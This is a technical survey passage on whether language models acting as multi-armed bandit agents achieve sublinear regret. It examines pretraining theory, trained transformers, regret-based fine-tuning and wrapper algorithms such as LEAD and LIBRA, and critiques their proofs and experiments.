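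Phan and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds with two arms whose mean rewards were 0.6 and 0.5, and a prior that wrongly favoured the second. Regret rose when the sampling distribution was 4.5 times the correct width, and also when it was 0.3 times the correct width. The narrow version mostly stayed on the wrong arm. They stress that low regret is still possible with a small constant error, but that keeping the error small isn't enough to guarantee it. For some of their error measures, occasional random choices restore sublinear regret if the probability of a random choice falls to zero but its sum over all rounds is infinite.

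Real models are nowhere near this close. In the planet experiment, the models almost always chose Planet X first, whereas Thompson sampling with a uniform prior would choose each planet half the time. The distance at the first choice is therefore nearly 0.5. A fixed first choice is harmless in itself, since UCB1 also has one, but a distance this large means Thompson sampling's guarantee can't be extended to these models by showing that they behave similarly.

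### When the history no longer fits

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If each past round takes 15 tokens, a window of a million tokens holds about 67,000 rounds. After that, the program that builds the prompt has to drop or summarise old rounds.

Dropping them rules out sublinear regret. Suppose the prompt shows only the last W rounds, without the round number, and the rewards are 0 or 1. There are three possibilities:

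- The policy never presses green W times in a row. On a problem where green is best, it then presses a wrong button at least once every W rounds.
- The policy sometimes fills the whole window with green and then never leaves. This can happen by chance on any problem, including those where blue is best.
- The policy sometimes leaves green after a window full of green presses, for example when enough of them have paid 0. Such a window keeps recurring at a steady rate even when green is best, so the policy keeps pressing wrong buttons at a steady rate.

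In each case, regret is linear on some problem. The argument fails if the prompt also includes the round number, because the policy can then explore less in later rounds.

The effect depends on the window length W. To keep twelve presses of each wrong button visible in a window of 1,000 rounds, the policy must press wrong buttons in 48 of every 1,000 rounds, which adds about 960 to the regret over 100,000 rounds. With a window of 67,000 rounds, keeping twelve presses of each visible adds about 14.

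A summarised history stays short and avoids the difficulty with the five arms, but it can still lose information needed for a bound that holds on every bandit problem. If the summary rounds averages to two decimals, arms with means of 0.601 and 0.599 both eventually show 0.60, and the averages no longer show which arm is better.

### Could pre-training produce a good algorithm?

Park and colleagues give a theoretical explanation of why a language model might have sublinear regret without special training. If a model reproduces the decisions of the people who wrote its training text with an error of at most ε, and losses are at most 1, its regret is within about εT of theirs. The bound on this gap grows like T instead of T² because the model sees the losses of all the arms and its choices don't affect those losses, so a stray choice doesn't change the later history. An error of 0.01 still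 allows an extra regret of 20 over 2,000 rounds and 1,000 over 100,000. If the people had linear regret, the result doesn't show that the model's regret is sublinear.

The main theorem assumes training text in which each passage concerns one decision. The passage reports several noisy measurements of each option's hidden true loss, then names the option with the lowest true loss. The text doesn't need to show anyone playing a bandit problem well. In the paper's example, a passage records that a user clicked movie A three times, movie B eight times and movie C five times, and that the user named B as their favourite in a survey. The clicks are imperfect evidence of the user's taste, but the survey answer comes from the user, who knows which movie they like best.

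A model that predicts such text perfectly must output each option with the probability that it is the best one given the measurements, as Thompson sampling does. If the hidden losses and the measurement errors follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the model's choice probabilities match those of follow-the-perturbed-leader with noise of standard deviation σ√(t + 1) added to each option's total after t measurements.

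Park and colleagues bound the algorithm's regret by 4(σ + 1/σ)√(T ln K) when there are K arms and losses are at most 1. With σ = 1 and five arms, the bound is about 450 at T = 2,000 and 3,200 at T = 100,000. It holds for every sequence of losses, including adversarial ones, even though the training text contains only decisions whose true losses stay fixed.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the writer knows the right answer. Suppose the writer had only the measurements and named the option with the smallest total. A perfect predictor would then learn to do the same, with no randomness, and this rule has linear regret on some sequences. So the useful randomness comes from writers who know more than they put in the text. This is plausible for people reporting their favourite movies, but much less so for a log of someone choosing between slot machines, because the player knew only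 what is in the log.

The model also has to predict the text perfectly at every history length up to T. The assumption of normal distributions matters less. Park and colleagues show that the hidden losses can follow other smooth distributions, as long as they are independent and identically distributed across options, though this adds regret of order K² log T. The training text may also include passages unrelated to decisions, provided that the assumptions hold for text that follows a decision-making prompt. But the theorem doesn't cover the further training that commercial chat models go through after this stage.

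In the main result, the model sees the losses of all the arms, so it doesn't need to explore. The theorem extends to bandit feedback, where only the chosen arm's loss is visible, but only for a procedure that converts each observed loss into a loss estimate for every arm before passing it to the model. The guarantee doesn't apply when the prompt gives the model a plain list of choices and rewards.

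Park and colleagues tested how well the theory describes GPT-4. They estimated the noise level σ from half of their data and used it to predict GPT-4's behaviour in the other half. The predictions matched its regret well on the sequences where it had done well. The theory failed on the noisy alternating losses and on the losses that always penalised GPT-4's favoured arm, even when they fitted a separate noise level for every round. The theorem guarantees sublinear regret on every bounded sequence, so a model that met its assumptions would have had sublinear regret on those sequences too. Park and colleagues accept that the assumptions may not hold for models such as GPT-4.

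### Does the model need added exploration?

*From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model that plans for a robot or other device. In each of T episodes, the model proposes subgoals, a second component carries them out, and a third describes the result in words. The model doesn't know which of a finite number of possible worlds it is in. For the five buttons, an episode is a single press, and there are five possible worlds, one for each button that could be best.

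Their training data pair histories with the choices of an expert who knows the true world. This resembles Park and colleagues' assumption, and so does its consequence. A perfectly trained model works out the probability of each world from the history and then picks an expert's choice at random with those probabilities. He and colleagues prove that on some problem the regret of a planner that always follows this advice is at least

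0.5 T × (1 − 1/N)ᵀ,

where N is the number of possible worlds. They describe this regret as linear, but that is true only if N grows along with T. With 2,000 worlds and 2,000 episodes, the formula gives about 368. With the same 2,000 worlds and 100,000 episodes, it gives practically zero, as it does with five worlds and 100 episodes. So the result shows that following the advice fails when there are about as many possibilities as chances to test them. It doesn't show linear regret on a fixed problem, and it doesn't conflict with the guarantees for Thompson sampling.

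The proposed remedy is to ignore the model in a random fraction of episodes and follow an exploration policy instead. The resulting regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the exploration policy can tell any two worlds apart, and the size of the bound depends on how fast it does so. On the five buttons, random presses distinguish the worlds slowly, and the formula for the exploration rate gives about 58% of rounds at T = 2,000 and 10% at T = 100,000. Exploration alone would add about 1,500 to the regret over 100,000 rounds. A perfect model would do much better on the five buttons without this added exploration, because every press already helps to tell the five worlds apart.

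These results assume a perfect model. For an imperfect one, He and colleagues add a term to the regret bound equal to the training error times T, so a constant error again allows linear regret. An error of 0.01 adds 1,000 to the bound over 100,000 single-press episodes. The guarantee also covers only as many episodes as each training sequence contains, so a model trained on sequences of 100 episodes has no guarantee for the 101st.

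The training error is also an average over the histories in the training data, so the error on a particular history can be larger. To apply the average to new histories, He and colleagues assume that no history is more than a fixed number of times likelier in use than in training, and they multiply the model's average error by that number, which can be enormous. If the training histories came from random presses of five buttons, a policy that is sure to press blue 100 times in a row makes that sequence 5¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. No realistic training error is small enough to make up for that. The assumption is reasonable only if the training histories came from policies similar to the one in use. Companies could arrange this by training a model on bandit problems, but nobody knows whether the assumption holds for ordinary web text.

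### A lower bound for dueling bandits

Xia and colleagues prove a lower bound on the regret of a language model that plays a dueling bandit on its own. For some set of preferences among K arms, an attacker who can tamper with the model's input up to a budget Φ(T) can force expected regret of at least order Φ(T) or T/K, whichever is smaller. With five arms and 2,000 rounds, T/K is 400.

The theorem assumes that, with the original prompt, the model's worst-case behaviour is to pick pairs of arms uniformly at random. A policy that does this has linear regret even without an attacker, and on arms A to E its strong regret grows by about 0.29 per round. The theorem therefore adds little to what its assumption already implies, and it doesn't cover models that learn from their duels. The assumption also doesn't describe GPT-4 Turbo, whose duels in the paper's experiments were far from random.

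## What is guaranteed when a model is trained to have low regret?

Training can give a policy a regret guarantee, which off-the-shelf language models lack. But the proofs cover small networks that read numbers instead of text, and most bound the average regret over problems like those in training. No theorem seems to bound the regret of a full-sized language model trained with any of the methods below.

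### Copying an algorithm

Laskin and colleagues introduced algorithm distillation in 2022. It teaches a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm:

1. Run the algorithm, for example UCB, on many problems and record every choice and reward.
2. Train the transformer to predict each choice from the record up to that point.
3. Freeze the weights and let the transformer play a new problem, adding each choice and reward to its input.

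A model trained to imitate a bandit algorithm will at best copy it, including its weaknesses. Nie and colleagues used this approach to fine-tune language models in *EVOLvE* (2024). In their 2025 paper on training by regret, Park and colleagues criticise it for fixing the number of arms and the horizon in advance. It also needs a good algorithm to copy, and it trains only the model's final choice, not its reasoning.

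Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, work out when such a copy has low regret. They prove that a transformer can approximate Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a relative of UCB1 for linear bandits, in which an arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of its known features. They also prove that training finds a good copy if some setting of the weights can represent the algorithm and there are enough recorded runs. Training needs more runs when the network is larger or when the algorithm that chose the recorded arms differs from the one the model has to imitate. In algorithm distillation, these two algorithms are the same.

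With a finite number of training runs, the copy is imperfect, and its errors can add regret that grows like T². If the error per round shrinks at the usual rate, as one over the square root of the number of runs, then keeping the added regret within order √T takes a number of runs that grows like T³. Going from 100 rounds to 1,000 would take 1,000 times as many runs. Lin and colleagues also fix the number of rounds in advance, and they bound the average regret over a stated distribution of problems.

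### Learning to name the best arm

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trains a transformer on correct answers instead of an algorithm's choices. Each training example for its Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) pairs a history from a random five-armed problem with the problem's best arm, which the trainer knows from having generated the problem. The arms' means were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and their rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The network was a GPT-2-style transformer that read no text, and nobody showed it how to explore.

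A network trained to predict the best button still explores, as long as it picks buttons at random with the probabilities it outputs. Suppose the training problems are the five versions of the five-arm problem, each with a different button paying 0.6. Among training examples in which blue has been pressed once and paid 0, blue is the best button in 1/7 and each of the others in 3/14. A network that predicts the best button as well as possible outputs these fractions as its probabilities, which are exactly those of Thompson sampling with the five problems as its prior.

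Lee and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds in general under two conditions. The network must predict perfectly after every history, and whoever chose the arms in the training histories must have known nothing about the problem beyond what the history showed. If experts who know the best arm make some of the training choices, the network can learn that often-chosen arms tend to be good. Lee and colleagues trained a network on such data, and it behaved like an algorithm that avoids uncertain arms.

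In the main experiment, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) played 200 new problems for 500 rounds each, and its regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. Its regret stayed low when the reward noise changed. On linear bandits, DPT nearly matched LinUCB without knowing the arms' features, although its training histories came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the linear structure. It could do better than the algorithm in its training data because it was trained to predict each problem's best arm rather than the algorithm's choices.

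*Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) applies the same idea to a pretrained language model, though on problems with changing states rather than bandits. Fine-tuning on optimal decisions roughly halved the shortfall from optimal performance in long runs. But the prompt for each new problem included sample runs of the optimal policy on that problem, so the model had little need to explore.

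### Problems outside the training distribution

For bandits, Lee and colleagues bound the average regret over test problems by order C√(KT), up to logarithmic factors, where C is the largest factor by which any problem is more common in the test than in training. Suppose the arms' means are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training and between 0.35 and 0.65 in the test. With five arms, C is then about 412. At T = 2,000, the bound is about 41,000 if its constant is 1, but no policy's regret could exceed 600. If the test is one fixed problem, such as the five arms, C is infinite.

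The policy may still be good where this bound is useless. A network that perfectly predicts the best arm for 0/1 rewards, with training means spread evenly between 0 and 1, is Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, so the logarithmic bound of Kaufmann and colleagues would apply to it on every such problem. A guarantee for each problem therefore needs a broad training distribution and near-perfect prediction, including after histories that are rare in training.

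If the training distribution is narrow, regret can grow linearly on other problems even when the network predicts perfectly in training. Suppose that in every training problem one button gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.5. The network learns that a reward of 0 divides a button's odds of being the good one, relative to each other button, by 5, and that a reward of 1 multiplies them by 1.8. Now give it the five-button problem where blue gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the rest with probability 0.4. On a log scale, each press lowers blue's score by 0.29 on average and a wrong button's by 0.73, so all five buttons soon look bad. The policy always presses the button that looks least bad, which keeps the scores roughly level, so it presses blue about 2.5 times as often as each wrong button. Blue gets only 39% of the presses, and regret keeps growing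 by 0.12 a round, reaching about 246 at T = 2,000.

The outcome is even worse if blue was never the best button in training, because a perfect predictor then gives blue a probability of zero after every history and loses 0.2 a round.

The experiments with different noise show that DPT tolerates some change, but not how much. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the model's prediction errors stay within a fixed multiple of their training level in the situations that the policy itself brings about. Their theorem concerns a single attention layer and averages over normally distributed tasks.

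### Training on regret itself

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park and colleagues proposed a training objective, the regret-loss, that requires neither an algorithm to imitate nor a label for the best arm. The trainer generates random sequences of losses, runs the network on them, computes its regret, and adjusts the weights to reduce a function of that regret, such as its square. Park and colleagues prove that low regret on the training sequences carries over to new sequences from the same distribution. This guarantee again holds on average.

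They also prove the stronger result that minimising the regret-loss can make a network with a single attention layer behave exactly like follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), which has sublinear regret on every sequence of bounded losses. The network's output in this result is a point in a ball, and a correction after training moves the output back into the ball if it falls outside. The corresponding result for outputs that are probabilities over arms was only a conjecture until 2026.

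*Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) proves that the gradient of the regret-loss is zero at certain weights that make the layer run FTRL. With these weights, the layer adds up each arm's past losses and gives the arm a probability proportional to exp(−k × its total loss), where k is the learning rate. The gradient is zero for some k of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, so training would leave these weights where they are. The proof uses symmetry between the arms to reduce the problem to one variable, k. The average squared regret falls as k rises from near zero and rises again at around 1/√T, so it has a minimum in between.

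This doesn't show that training reaches those weights. Park and Ozdaglar tested that separately, with three arms, 20 rounds and three random starting points. The trained layers came close to FTRL. On average, matching it would require moving only 2.7% of the probability. Networks with two and four layers had a regret of about 4.4 and 4.3, respectively, compared with 7.0 for uniform play.

The learning rate also fits only the horizon used in training. In the 20-round experiment, the best-fitting rate was about 0.45. Suppose FTRL keeps that rate on a longer problem where two arms take turns having a loss of 1 and the third has a loss of 1 every round. FTRL puts more probability on whichever of the two arms has the lower total loss so far, and that arm has a loss of 1 in the next round. Regret therefore grows by about 0.055 a round, reaching about 110 after 2,000 rounds and 5,500 after 100,000.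 Keeping regret sublinear would require a smaller learning rate for each longer horizon.

The same paper covers swap regret, which measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing every play of one arm with another arm. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds, arm C gives 1 in even rounds, and all other rewards are 0. Over T rounds, an agent that alternates between A and B gets a total reward of T/2. No single arm gives more, so its ordinary regret is zero. Replacing every B with C would have given T, so its swap regret is T/2. In repeated games, if every player's swap regret is sublinear, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by replacing any one action with another. Park and Ozdaglar build a layer with one attention head per arm and show that the gradient is also zero at the weights that match Blum and Mansour's low-swap-regret algorithm.

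All these single-layer proofs assume that the network receives the loss of every arm in every round, so they don't show how a network could learn to explore. Park and Ozdaglar leave bandit feedback as an open problem.

### Keeping the lowest-regret runs

A language model produces words one at a time, which makes it hard to adjust its weights directly from the regret of a whole run. In November 2025, Park and colleagues proposed Iterative Regret-Minimization Fine-Tuning, which avoids this by selecting runs:

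1. Generate M decision problems in words, such as a startup choosing between three pricing models, with randomly generated rewards.
2. Let the model play each problem L times, with random sampling so that the runs differ.
3. Compute the regret of each run and keep the k runs with the lowest regret.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce those runs word for word, including its written reasoning.
5. Repeat with the updated model.

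They trained Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3-8B on three arms and 25 rounds, with 100 problems, ten runs per problem and three repetitions. For GPT-4o mini, they used 200 problems, five runs per problem and five repetitions. In every case they kept only the best run. They estimate that training GPT-4o mini on T rounds would cost half a dollar times T², or about $310 for 25 rounds and $2 million for 2,000.

The table gives the highest regret in any run on new bandit problems, with rewards from 0 to 10. The p-value comes from a test of whether training lowered the distribution of regret.

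| Test | Untrained | Trained | UCB | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, normal rewards, 50 rounds | 132 | 49 | 26 | 0.44 |
| Gemma, gamma rewards, 50 rounds | 195 | 172 | 41 | 0.28 |
| Qwen, gamma rewards, 100 rounds | 228 | 187 | 55 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini, normal rewards, 100 rounds | 173 | 144 | 227 | 0.09 |
| The same, with problems written by Gemini | 395 | 365 | 142 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini, five arms, 100 rounds | 425 | 434 | 285 | 0.73 |

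Training lowered the highest regret in five of these six tests, but no p-value is below 0.05. The highest regret in a set of runs is a very noisy measure. UCB ignores the wording of a problem, so the two tests with normal rewards, three arms and 100 rounds were identical for it, yet its highest regret was 227 in one and 142 in the other. UCB is a weak baseline here, because the paper's formula doesn't scale up the UCB1 bonus for rewards that range from 0 to 10.

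Park and colleagues also tested problems whose mean rewards drift over time. With three arms and 100 rounds, training reduced GPT-4o mini's highest regret from 428 to 370, but the share of runs that never chose the best arm in the last 2% of rounds rose from 0.18 to 0.22. When the models saw the rewards of all arms, training cut Gemma's average regret from 28.5 to 12.1 on one type of reward but left it almost unchanged on another.

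For the small numerical transformers also trained in the paper, some of the evidence that regret grows sublinearly seems to rest on a mislabelled statistic. The paper reports a growth exponent of 6.665 for one baseline over 100 rounds. Regret can't grow faster than linearly in T in the long run, so this number is probably regret per round. A value below 1 would then show only that the policy's regret averages less than one unit per round.

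### Can a lucky run win?

The lowest regret in a set of runs may come from luck rather than skill. In the five-armed bandit, an agent that tries every button has a regret of at least 0.8. An agent that picks one button at random and presses it forever has zero regret if that button is blue. In that case it has lower regret than every agent that explores, however long the run.

Suppose half of a model's runs explore sensibly and the other half stick to one random button. If the best button's position varies, each run has a 10% chance of sticking to the best button. With ten runs per problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one does, and the trainer then keeps that run. If the fine-tuned model sticks to one button as often as the kept runs did, the share of sticking runs rises from 50% to 65%, 75% and then 80% over three repetitions. Long-run regret would rise from about 0.08 to 0.13 per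 round, even though the trainer selected for low regret every time.

Under these assumptions, the share eventually settles at about 84%. With five or fewer runs per problem, it would shrink towards zero, because lucky runs would win less often. Park and colleagues trained on three arms, where the share would settle near 98% with ten runs and near 78% with five.

Their theorem avoids the problem because of its assumptions. A single attention layer learns from infinitely many runs per problem, of which the trainer keeps only the best. The kept run plays the arm that turns out best in hindsight. The layer receives every arm's past rewards but no future ones, so the best it can do is average over the possible futures. This average favours the arms with the best record so far, and the result is FTRL. With bandit feedback, the history consists of the kept run's own choices. The kept runs on the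 five arms would press blue in every round, with blue's position differing between runs. The easiest way to predict them is to repeat the first choice regardless of the rewards.

Noise in the rewards adds more luck. For the open models, Park and colleagues compute regret from the rewards a run actually received, not the true means of the arms it chose. In their normal-reward problems, chance alone varies the total reward over 25 rounds by about 10 points. If each run draws its own rewards, the luckiest of ten equally good runs is about 16 points above average. Always playing the best arm earns only about 21 points more than playing at random. For GPT-4o mini, they compute regret from the probabilities the model outputs in each round. This removes some of the luck, but a confident first guess that happens to be right still lowers the measured regret.

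The paper doesn't appear to include a control for any of this. One control would be to fine-tune a second model on randomly chosen runs, and another would be to report regret separately for runs that began on a wrong arm. The paper does include tests of the trained models on new problems, and the results don't show the models getting stuck on one arm. Suffix failures were generally less common after training, and GPT-4o mini tried its arms broadly at first and then concentrated on fewer. The benefits of training may therefore have outweighed the effect of luck, at least over 100 rounds.

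### Reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning

Reinforcement learning also uses the bad runs. It makes choices more likely if they earned more than expected and less likely if they earned less, so unlucky runs in which the model stuck to a wrong button make sticking less likely. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (ICLR 2026), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters this way. In each round, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and a choice. The training used proximal policy optimization, a standard method, with penalties for drifting too far from the original model and for malformed answers.

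Schmied and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms over 50 rounds, comparing them with UCB and random play. Before training, even the larger models tried only about 65% of the arms in the 10-arm problems and 45% in the 20-arm problems. Training increased exploration and helped the models act on their own correct reasoning. The researchers still describe the trained models' exploration as sub-optimal, so they also tested added exploration, including epsilon-greedy. Training on examples from an expert algorithm and giving the model more tokens for reasoning also worked well.

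Trying only a few arms can be reasonable over such short runs. With 20 arms and 50 rounds, an agent trying every arm equally gets only two or three presses on each, and Bayati and colleagues showed that Greedy can do very well when there are more than about √T arms. Training a model to maximise reward over 50 rounds gives it no incentive to learn how much to explore over 50,000. Reinforcement learning removes the bias towards lucky runs, but the model's behaviour still depends on its training horizon, and no regret theorem covers the trained models at any horizon.

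## Can an algorithm around the model restore the guarantee?

An algorithm around the model can restore the guarantee if it can overrule the model and keeps trying arms that the model ignores. The algorithm's own regret bound then largely holds, with some extra regret from testing the model's advice. Several published designs fail one of these two conditions.

The simplest design does not restore the guarantee. GPT-4 Turbo rarely settled on one arm in the dueling experiments, so Xia and colleagues made it commit to the first arm it chose for both sides of a duel. This usually worked, but on the harder problem it sometimes locked in a wrong arm, because exploration still ended based on the model's choice.

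### LEAD: testing the model's proposals

Their main design, LEAD, makes the model's proposals win their place in duels. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the summary of past duels and names two of the arms still in play.
2. LEAD duels these two arms until one has a clear lead or the match reaches a fixed limit.
3. The winner plays each remaining arm in turn, under the same limit.
4. If the winner loses none of these matches, LEAD checks it in a second set of matches and then settles on it.
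5. If it loses one, LEAD runs a round of Interleaved Filter, the search algorithm of Yue and colleagues, starting from an arm that LEAD picks using the recorded win rates. Arms that clearly lose drop out.
6. If several arms remain, LEAD asks the model again.

Theorem 4.2 bounds LEAD's regret under the same assumptions that Interleaved Filter needs. Whatever the model proposes, strong and weak regret are at most of order (K/gap) log T, up to further powers of log T, where "gap" is the difference between the best and second-best arms. If the model's pair includes the best arm in every round from T₀ on, weak regret is also at most of order T₀ + (K/gap) log K.

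The hidden powers of log T make the two bounds hard to compare, but in the proof, good advice replaces the factor ln T with ln(K ln T) after T₀. With five arms, this lowers the factor from 7.6 to 3.6 at 2,000 rounds, and from 13.8 to 4.2 at a million. The second bound depends on the model only through T₀, which nobody can know during a run because it depends on what happens in all later rounds.

Theorem 4.3 rules out an algorithm that skips the tests and brings weak regret down to T₀ alone. To do this for every model, it would have to include the proposed arm in every duel from the moment the model names it, so a model that always names a wrong arm would cause linear regret. Xia and colleagues conclude that the extra (K/gap) log K is almost tight, but their proof shows that some extra regret is unavoidable without showing how much.

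The first bound, which is supposed to hold for any model, also seems to have a flaw in its proof. In the proof, the phase where LEAD tests the model's arms takes on the order of K/gap duels, but the match limit of (16/gap²) ln(K ln T) duels allows on the order of K/gap². Suppose the best of five arms beats the second best 51% of the time and each of the other three 90% of the time, and those three are almost equally strong. If the model proposes two of those three, their match can last about 680,000 duels in a million-round run, with a strong regret of 0.8 per duel. That adds about 540,000 to the regret, while (K/gap) ln T is about 6,900. Interleaved Filter's rotation prevents such long matches. LEAD's bound probably needs another factor of 1/gap, although regret on a fixed problem would still grow slowly.

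### The setting with the guarantee and the setting with the best curves

The match limit depends on the gap, which nobody knows in advance. On the easier dueling problem the gap is 0.214, so the limit at 2,000 rounds is about 1,270 duels per match. Xia and colleagues instead tried limits of 50, 100 and 200 duels and got the best results with 50.

They also tuned the confidence parameter δ, which sets how large a lead an arm needs to win a match. Its win rate after n duels must exceed one half by more than √(ln(1/δ)/n). The theorem's value of δ for the checks and for Interleaved Filter is 1/(TK²), which is 0.00002 for K = 5 arms and T = 2,000 rounds. The best curves used 0.4, which lets four straight wins decide a match instead of at least 44.

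With δ = 0.4, LEAD had lower strong regret than all the baselines, but with δ = 0.1 its strong regret was slightly higher than theirs. The looser setting avoids most of the regret that comes from testing. A search that starts from the best arm adds about 13 to strong regret at δ = 0.4, compared with about 150 at the theorem's value of δ.

But the best arm can lose four duels in a row. On the easier problem, it would lose its first four duels against at least one of its four rivals in about 1% of runs. If LEAD then drops it for good and settles on the second-best arm, the loss averaged over all runs is about 0.004 a round, which adds up to about 9 over 2,000 rounds and 440 over 100,000. An experiment with five runs would include no such failure about 95% of the time. The tuning was also done on the same problem that Xia and colleagues used for the comparison.

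In a separate run with the theorem's value of δ, LEAD settled on the best arm within 2,000 rounds, as Interleaved Filter did, and the paper describes LEAD's strong regret as near-optimal, with low variance. These results held with the original prompt, with the false history that had misled GPT-4 Turbo on its own, and with a prompt that told the model to minimise its reward.

This is good evidence that the takeover works when the advice is bad, but 2,000 rounds are too few to confirm logarithmic growth. The setting that beat the other algorithms didn't use the theorem's δ, so no single setting has been shown to have both the theorem's guarantee and the better performance.

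### The model as a reward predictor

Another way to combine the two is to let the model predict rewards and let a classical algorithm choose the arm. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits*, did this in two ways. (This is a different team from the one that tested GPT-5.5 on tables of past cases.)

Their first algorithm, TS-LLM, imitates Thompson sampling. In each round it asks the model to predict each arm's reward from the history, using a separate query per arm, and plays the arm with the highest prediction. The randomness of the model's answers provides the exploration. The temperature falls over the run, which worked better than any fixed temperature they tried.

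Thompson sampling's guarantee doesn't apply here, because a temperature schedule lowers the randomness for all arms together, however often the agent has tried each one. If the blue button gives a reward of 0 on its first press and the model keeps predicting a reward near 0 for it, a low temperature makes the policy behave like Greedy. The model may well make vaguer predictions for untried arms, but the algorithm doesn't ensure this.

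The second algorithm, RO-LLM, sets the temperature to zero and explores using a formula from SquareCB, an algorithm by Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin. Each arm other than the predicted best is chosen with probability 1/(μ + γd), where d is how much worse its prediction is, and the predicted best arm gets the remaining probability. μ is usually K, the number of arms. Foster and Rakhlin proved that regret is then at most of order √(KTE), where E is the total squared error of the predictions over T rounds, provided that γ is chosen to suit T and E.

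E is the part of the bound that depends on the model. If the model's predictions for the five arms are always off by 0.05, E is 0.0025T and the bound grows by about 0.11 a round. The bound is sublinear only if the model's errors shrink, which is as hard to show for a language model as low regret.

With a fixed γ, regret would grow linearly even if the predictions were perfect. Sun and colleagues compared γ values of 1, 5 and 10. On the five arms with μ = 5 and γ = 10, the algorithm would choose each wrong arm in one round out of seven on average, and regret would grow by about 0.11 a round. So γ has to increase with the horizon, which makes the algorithm greedier.

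In their simulations, with 16 arms described by four numbers each, both algorithms had lower regret than GPT-3.5 choosing arms directly. On a data set where the arms were meaningful phrases, direct choice did about as well as TS-LLM, but on one where the arms were uninformative bare integers, TS-LLM did much better. These comparisons show that putting an algorithm around the model helps it, but they don't include a classical algorithm working alone, so they don't show whether using the model improves on that.

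*When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) includes classical algorithms and proposes a method called LLMP-UCB. The method asks the model several times, at temperature 0.6, to predict each arm's reward, then plays the arm with the highest mean prediction plus one standard deviation. The standard deviation replaces UCB1's bonus. If the model gives the same answer every time, the bonus is zero, even if the arm has little data. The bonus also lacks the logarithm that UCB1 needs to return to neglected arms. The paper proves no regret bound for the method.

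They tested it on contextual bandits, in which the agent sees information before each choice, such as a customer's profile, and the best arm depends on that information. The table shows regret in a simulated film-recommendation task, averaged over five runs. LinUCB assumes that rewards are a linear function of the features.

| Policy | Reward depends on features of the text | Reward linear in numbers | Reward quadratic or cubic in numbers |
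|---|---|---|---|
| LLMP-UCB, all arms in one query | 2.6 | 65.7 | 374.2 |
| LLMP-UCB, one arm per query | 17.2 | 54.2 | 378.6 |
| Model chooses the arm directly | 11.5 | 190.0 | 302.7 |
| LinUCB | 10.2 | 36.6 | 351.9 |
| Random | 27.6 | 256.2 | 568.2 |

No design has the lowest regret in every column. Berdica and colleagues write that one of their two variants matched or beat direct choice in every setting, but direct choice has the lowest regret in the last column, although the spread between runs is large. In sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, a lightweight numerical bandit given the text as a list of numbers often matched or beat the language models. Berdica and colleagues advise trying such a bandit first, unless the reward depends on a judgement about meaning.

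Newer models predict better but are still unreliable on harder problems. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models the raw reward history of five buttons and asked which had the highest average. GPT-5-mini was right every time, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 got worse as the histories grew. In a contextual task with text and non-linear rewards, GPT-5.2 did worse than a simple linear regression, which found the best arm about 70% of the time.

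### The model as a warm start

A language model with some knowledge of the arms could reduce a bandit algorithm's regret in its early rounds. *LIBRA* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for choosing medical treatments together with feasible changes to a patient's diet or exercise. In each round, the algorithm picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound, unless that option's confidence interval is wider than a threshold w. In that case, it follows the language model's recommendation.

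Suppose the model's recommendation is always within η of the best option. Cao and colleagues state that total regret is then at most

max(1, η/w) × min(wT, B(T)),

where B(T) is the bandit algorithm's own bound, of order √T up to logarithms. They also state that LIBRA follows the model in at most order log² T rounds. The factor η/w is the part that depends on the model. With η = 0.5 and w = 0.05, it multiplies the bound by 10. The abstract's claim that LIBRA never does worse than a pure bandit algorithm therefore requires w to be at least η, and the paper's discussion of the theorem acknowledges this.

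A more serious problem is that the algorithm as printed can keep following a bad model forever. With the five buttons, no patient features, and a model that always recommends green, η is 0.2. The bandit algorithm first picks a button it hasn't tried, whose interval is wide, so LIBRA follows the model and presses green. Green's interval narrows, but the other four stay wide because they are never pressed. The bandit algorithm therefore picks an untried button again, and LIBRA presses green again. This repeats in every round, with a loss of 0.2 each time, or 200,000 over a million rounds. Raising w to 0.3 doesn't help, although the stated bound would then be sublinear.

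The bound seems to add up the intervals of the bandit algorithm's picks as if LIBRA had played them. It would hold if the model's advice varied enough to narrow every arm's interval, which may happen when recommendations differ between patients. In experiments on simulated data and on records of patients with high blood pressure, LIBRA beat both LinUCB and the model alone. A simple repair would be to alternate between the model's picks and the bandit algorithm's picks in rounds with a wide interval. The bandit algorithm's picks would then narrow the intervals and so limit the number of rounds the model decides, whatever it recommends.

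An algorithm can also treat the model's reward predictions as extra observations and give them less weight as real data arrive, as in *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*. In the paper's 2026 experiments, a badly worded prompt raised regret above that of the same algorithm without the model, even though the model had relevant knowledge.

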